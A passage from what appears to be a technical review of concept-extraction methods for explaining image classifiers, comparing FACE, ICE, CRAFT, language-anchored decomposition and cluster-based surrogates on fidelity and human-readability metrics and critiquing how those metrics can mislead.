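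The usual NMF updates don't work with this penalty. FACE instead moves U and V a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, sets any negative entries to zero, and repeats.

*FACE* compares the method with ICE and CRAFT on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The *insertion score* is the average accuracy as the concepts return one by one, starting with the most important. The *deletion score* is the average drop in accuracy as they disappear in the same order. The results for ResNet-34 were:

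| Method | Reconstruction error | Divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | – | – | 0.691 | 0.510 |
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE is designed to reduce divergence even if reconstruction error rises, and it had the smallest divergence and the largest reconstruction error. The difference in divergence was clearer on MobileNetV2, at 0.221 for FACE and 0.400 for CRAFT. For pictures of trains in another dataset, COCO, CRAFT's rebuilt activations preserved only 40% of the correct predictions, while FACE's preserved all of them.

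It is less clear that the penalty caused the improvement. In a separate test on 10,000 ImageNet images, the average divergence was 0.302 for every penalty weight λ from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is practically no penalty, and 10⁻⁵ is the value the paper recommends for ImageNet. Larger weights made the divergence worse, raising it to 1.74 at λ = 10⁵. At the true minimum of the objective, a larger λ cannot increase the divergence, so the algorithm must not have reached that minimum.

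The starting point mattered far more. For one class, "golf", replacing a random start with one based on the structure of the activations cut the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. Some of FACE's advantage may therefore come from how it searches for a solution. But the form of the penalty also seems to have some effect, since replacing it with a penalty on the raw class scores raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315.

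The insertion and deletion scores also reward explanations whose first concept decides the prediction alone. Such explanations reach the highest scores the formulas allow with 25 concepts, which are 0.98 for insertion and 0.96 for deletion. One concept that merges the whole object would therefore score very well, although we would learn little from it about which parts the network uses.

### Starting from named concepts

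Language-anchored decomposition reaches similar scores without a penalty on the predictions. Akash and colleagues fix the weights U to CLIP's similarities for 25 phrases, so only the concept vectors remain to be found:

minimise ½‖A − UVᵀ‖², with V ≥ 0.

Ordinary NMF has to find two tables at once and can get stuck at a poor solution. With U fixed, the problem is convex, so any minimum the algorithm finds is the best one.

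Akash and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet classes with ResNet-34. Agreement is the share of images that kept their top class:

| Method | Agreement | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.997 | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.976 | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-anchored decomposition | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |

The perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks because each set of concepts comes from one class, so anything rebuilt from it tends to resemble that class. Ordinary NMF on the same activations also scored 1.000, but its deletion score was only 0.507, compared with 0.902 when the phrases fixed the weights. The comparison with FACE is not fully independent, since the two papers share an author.

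The method did well on photographs of the retina, with a deletion score of 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE. It scored only 0.418 on skin lesions, though the other methods scored lower. The named concepts mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the skin around it, while the network apparently relied on the texture inside.

A test on a vision transformer shows that fidelity can be high for the wrong reason. Agreement was 0.98, but removing concepts had almost no effect, with a deletion score of 0.02. This transformer computes its scores from a separate summary token. The researchers rebuilt the image patch tokens but left the summary token unchanged, so the original information could bypass the concepts. The concept maps were also vague. For example, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

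### Surrogate classifiers built on clusters

A *surrogate* is a simpler model trained to imitate another. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built one that predicts only through clusters. They chose four layers of a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. For each layer, a small network compressed the activations of a whole image to 20 numbers, and a clustering algorithm learned 15 clusters of these. The surrogate then predicts

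p(y | x) = Σₖ p(y | cluster k) p(cluster k | x).

The first factor is the share of the cluster's training images that are in class y, and the second is how strongly the new image belongs to the cluster. If an image belongs 80% to a cluster where nine in ten training images show horses, and 20% to a cluster where one in ten does, the probability of "horse" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The final prediction averages over the four layers.

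On CIFAR-10, the surrogate had 84.5% accuracy, compared with the network's 86.9%, and the two agreed on 92.3% of the test images. It did worse on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, where its accuracy was 51% and the network's was 59%. If chance accuracy is 5%, completeness, the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that the surrogate recovered, is (51 − 5)/(59 − 5), or about 0.85. But the two agreed on only 61% of the images, so the surrogate is a poor guide to the network's individual decisions on this dataset.

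Liu and Arık also tested the surrogate on people. In 316 trials, participants chose the training picture most similar to a test picture. They picked one suggested by the surrogate 130 times and one suggested by the distance between the network's last-layer activations 56 times. In another study, people's trust in a detector of faulty tiles averaged 3.67 out of 5 when they saw similar examples from the surrogate, and 2.59 when they saw random examples. These averages combine correct and wrong predictions, so the extra trust may not have been deserved.

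Later methods such as ICE, CRAFT and FACE keep the network's own final layers and feed them rebuilt activations, which ties the explanation more closely to the network under study. Concept bottleneck models instead replace the network with one that has to predict through concepts. Their explanations always match the model, but Kumar and Ahuja note that such models often perform worse than ordinary networks.

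### Fidelity and readability

Predictions are easy to preserve if the clusters don't have to be understandable. For a single class with a linear last layer, one could group images by their class score, with one cluster for scores from 0 to 1, another for 1 to 2, and so on. The centroids would reproduce every score to within 1, but a cluster could contain both a clear view of a wheel and a blurred view of a whole truck. An objective that measures only how well predictions are preserved doesn't penalize such clusters.

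The study of ICE gives the most direct evidence of a trade-off between preserving a model's predictions and producing concepts people can understand. PCA preserved predictions best, but on ResNet-50 with ImageNet, participants matched only about half as many regions correctly with PCA as with NMF. The trade-off is not strict, because NMF preserved predictions better than k-means without being harder to understand.

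More concepts make an explanation longer, and the apparent gain in fidelity can be misleading. Akash and colleagues varied the number of phrases per class. The table compares their scores with the highest possible ones, assuming the formulas in *FACE*:

| Concepts | Insertion | Highest possible | Deletion | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 |
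| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

Both scores and their limits rise with the number of concepts, so nearly all of the gain in insertion, and all of the gain in deletion between 10 and 25 concepts, could come from how the scores are calculated. An analyst who chose 100 concepts instead of 25 because of these scores would have four times as many to read, for little proven benefit.

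*Clarity* (2026), a study of concept bottleneck models, illustrates how a longer list of concepts can be less accurate. For a picture of chaparral, a kind of shrubland, the dataset marked 13 concepts as present. One model selected 20 concepts, ten of them correct. Another selected 54, but only 11 were correct.

A more powerful decoder can also make an explanation harder to use. When the decoder and the last layer are both linear, each concept makes a fixed contribution per unit of strength, and the contributions add up to the rebuilt score. Kůr and colleagues also tried a nonlinear decoder. With 50 concepts, they measured each contribution by removing one concept at a time, and the sum differed from the rebuilt score by more than 4 points on average.

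Some methods make their explanations more readable by leaving out concepts. ConEx, the method of Elisha and colleagues, keeps a named attribute only if it occurs often enough in pictures of the class and covers enough of the object. This removes many confusing concepts, but probably also watermarks and backgrounds, which a classifier may rely on.

Better presentation might help without changing the concepts. In a study with 38 volunteers, *FaCT* found that showing which pixels had triggered a concept raised its interpretability rating, by an average of about half a point out of five for concepts from early layers. The analysis covered concepts that had scored poorly without this help, so some might have scored higher the second time by chance.

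Several works tested both predictions and people:

| Method | Test of predictions | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | Removing and adding image segments | Spotting intruders, naming clusters |
| ICE | Agreement of labels and scores | Matching regions |
| CRAFT | Removing and adding concepts | Spotting intruders, predicting the network's answers |
| HU-MCD | Removing and adding image segments | Matching regions |
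| ConEx | Removing parts of the image | Matching regions |
| Liu and Arık's surrogate | Agreement of labels | Judging similarity, rating trust |
| FACE | Divergence, removing and adding concepts | None |
| Language-anchored decomposition | Agreement of labels, removing and adding concepts | None |

The two missing studies matter because both methods are designed to change which concepts the factorisation finds. *FACE* acknowledges that the effect of its penalty on human understanding is unknown. For the class "grey hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was facial features. The network may rely on the face, or the penalty may have produced a concept that is useful for prediction but hard to name. Repeating the matching task with concepts extracted at several values of λ would show whether people recognise them less well as the predictions improve.
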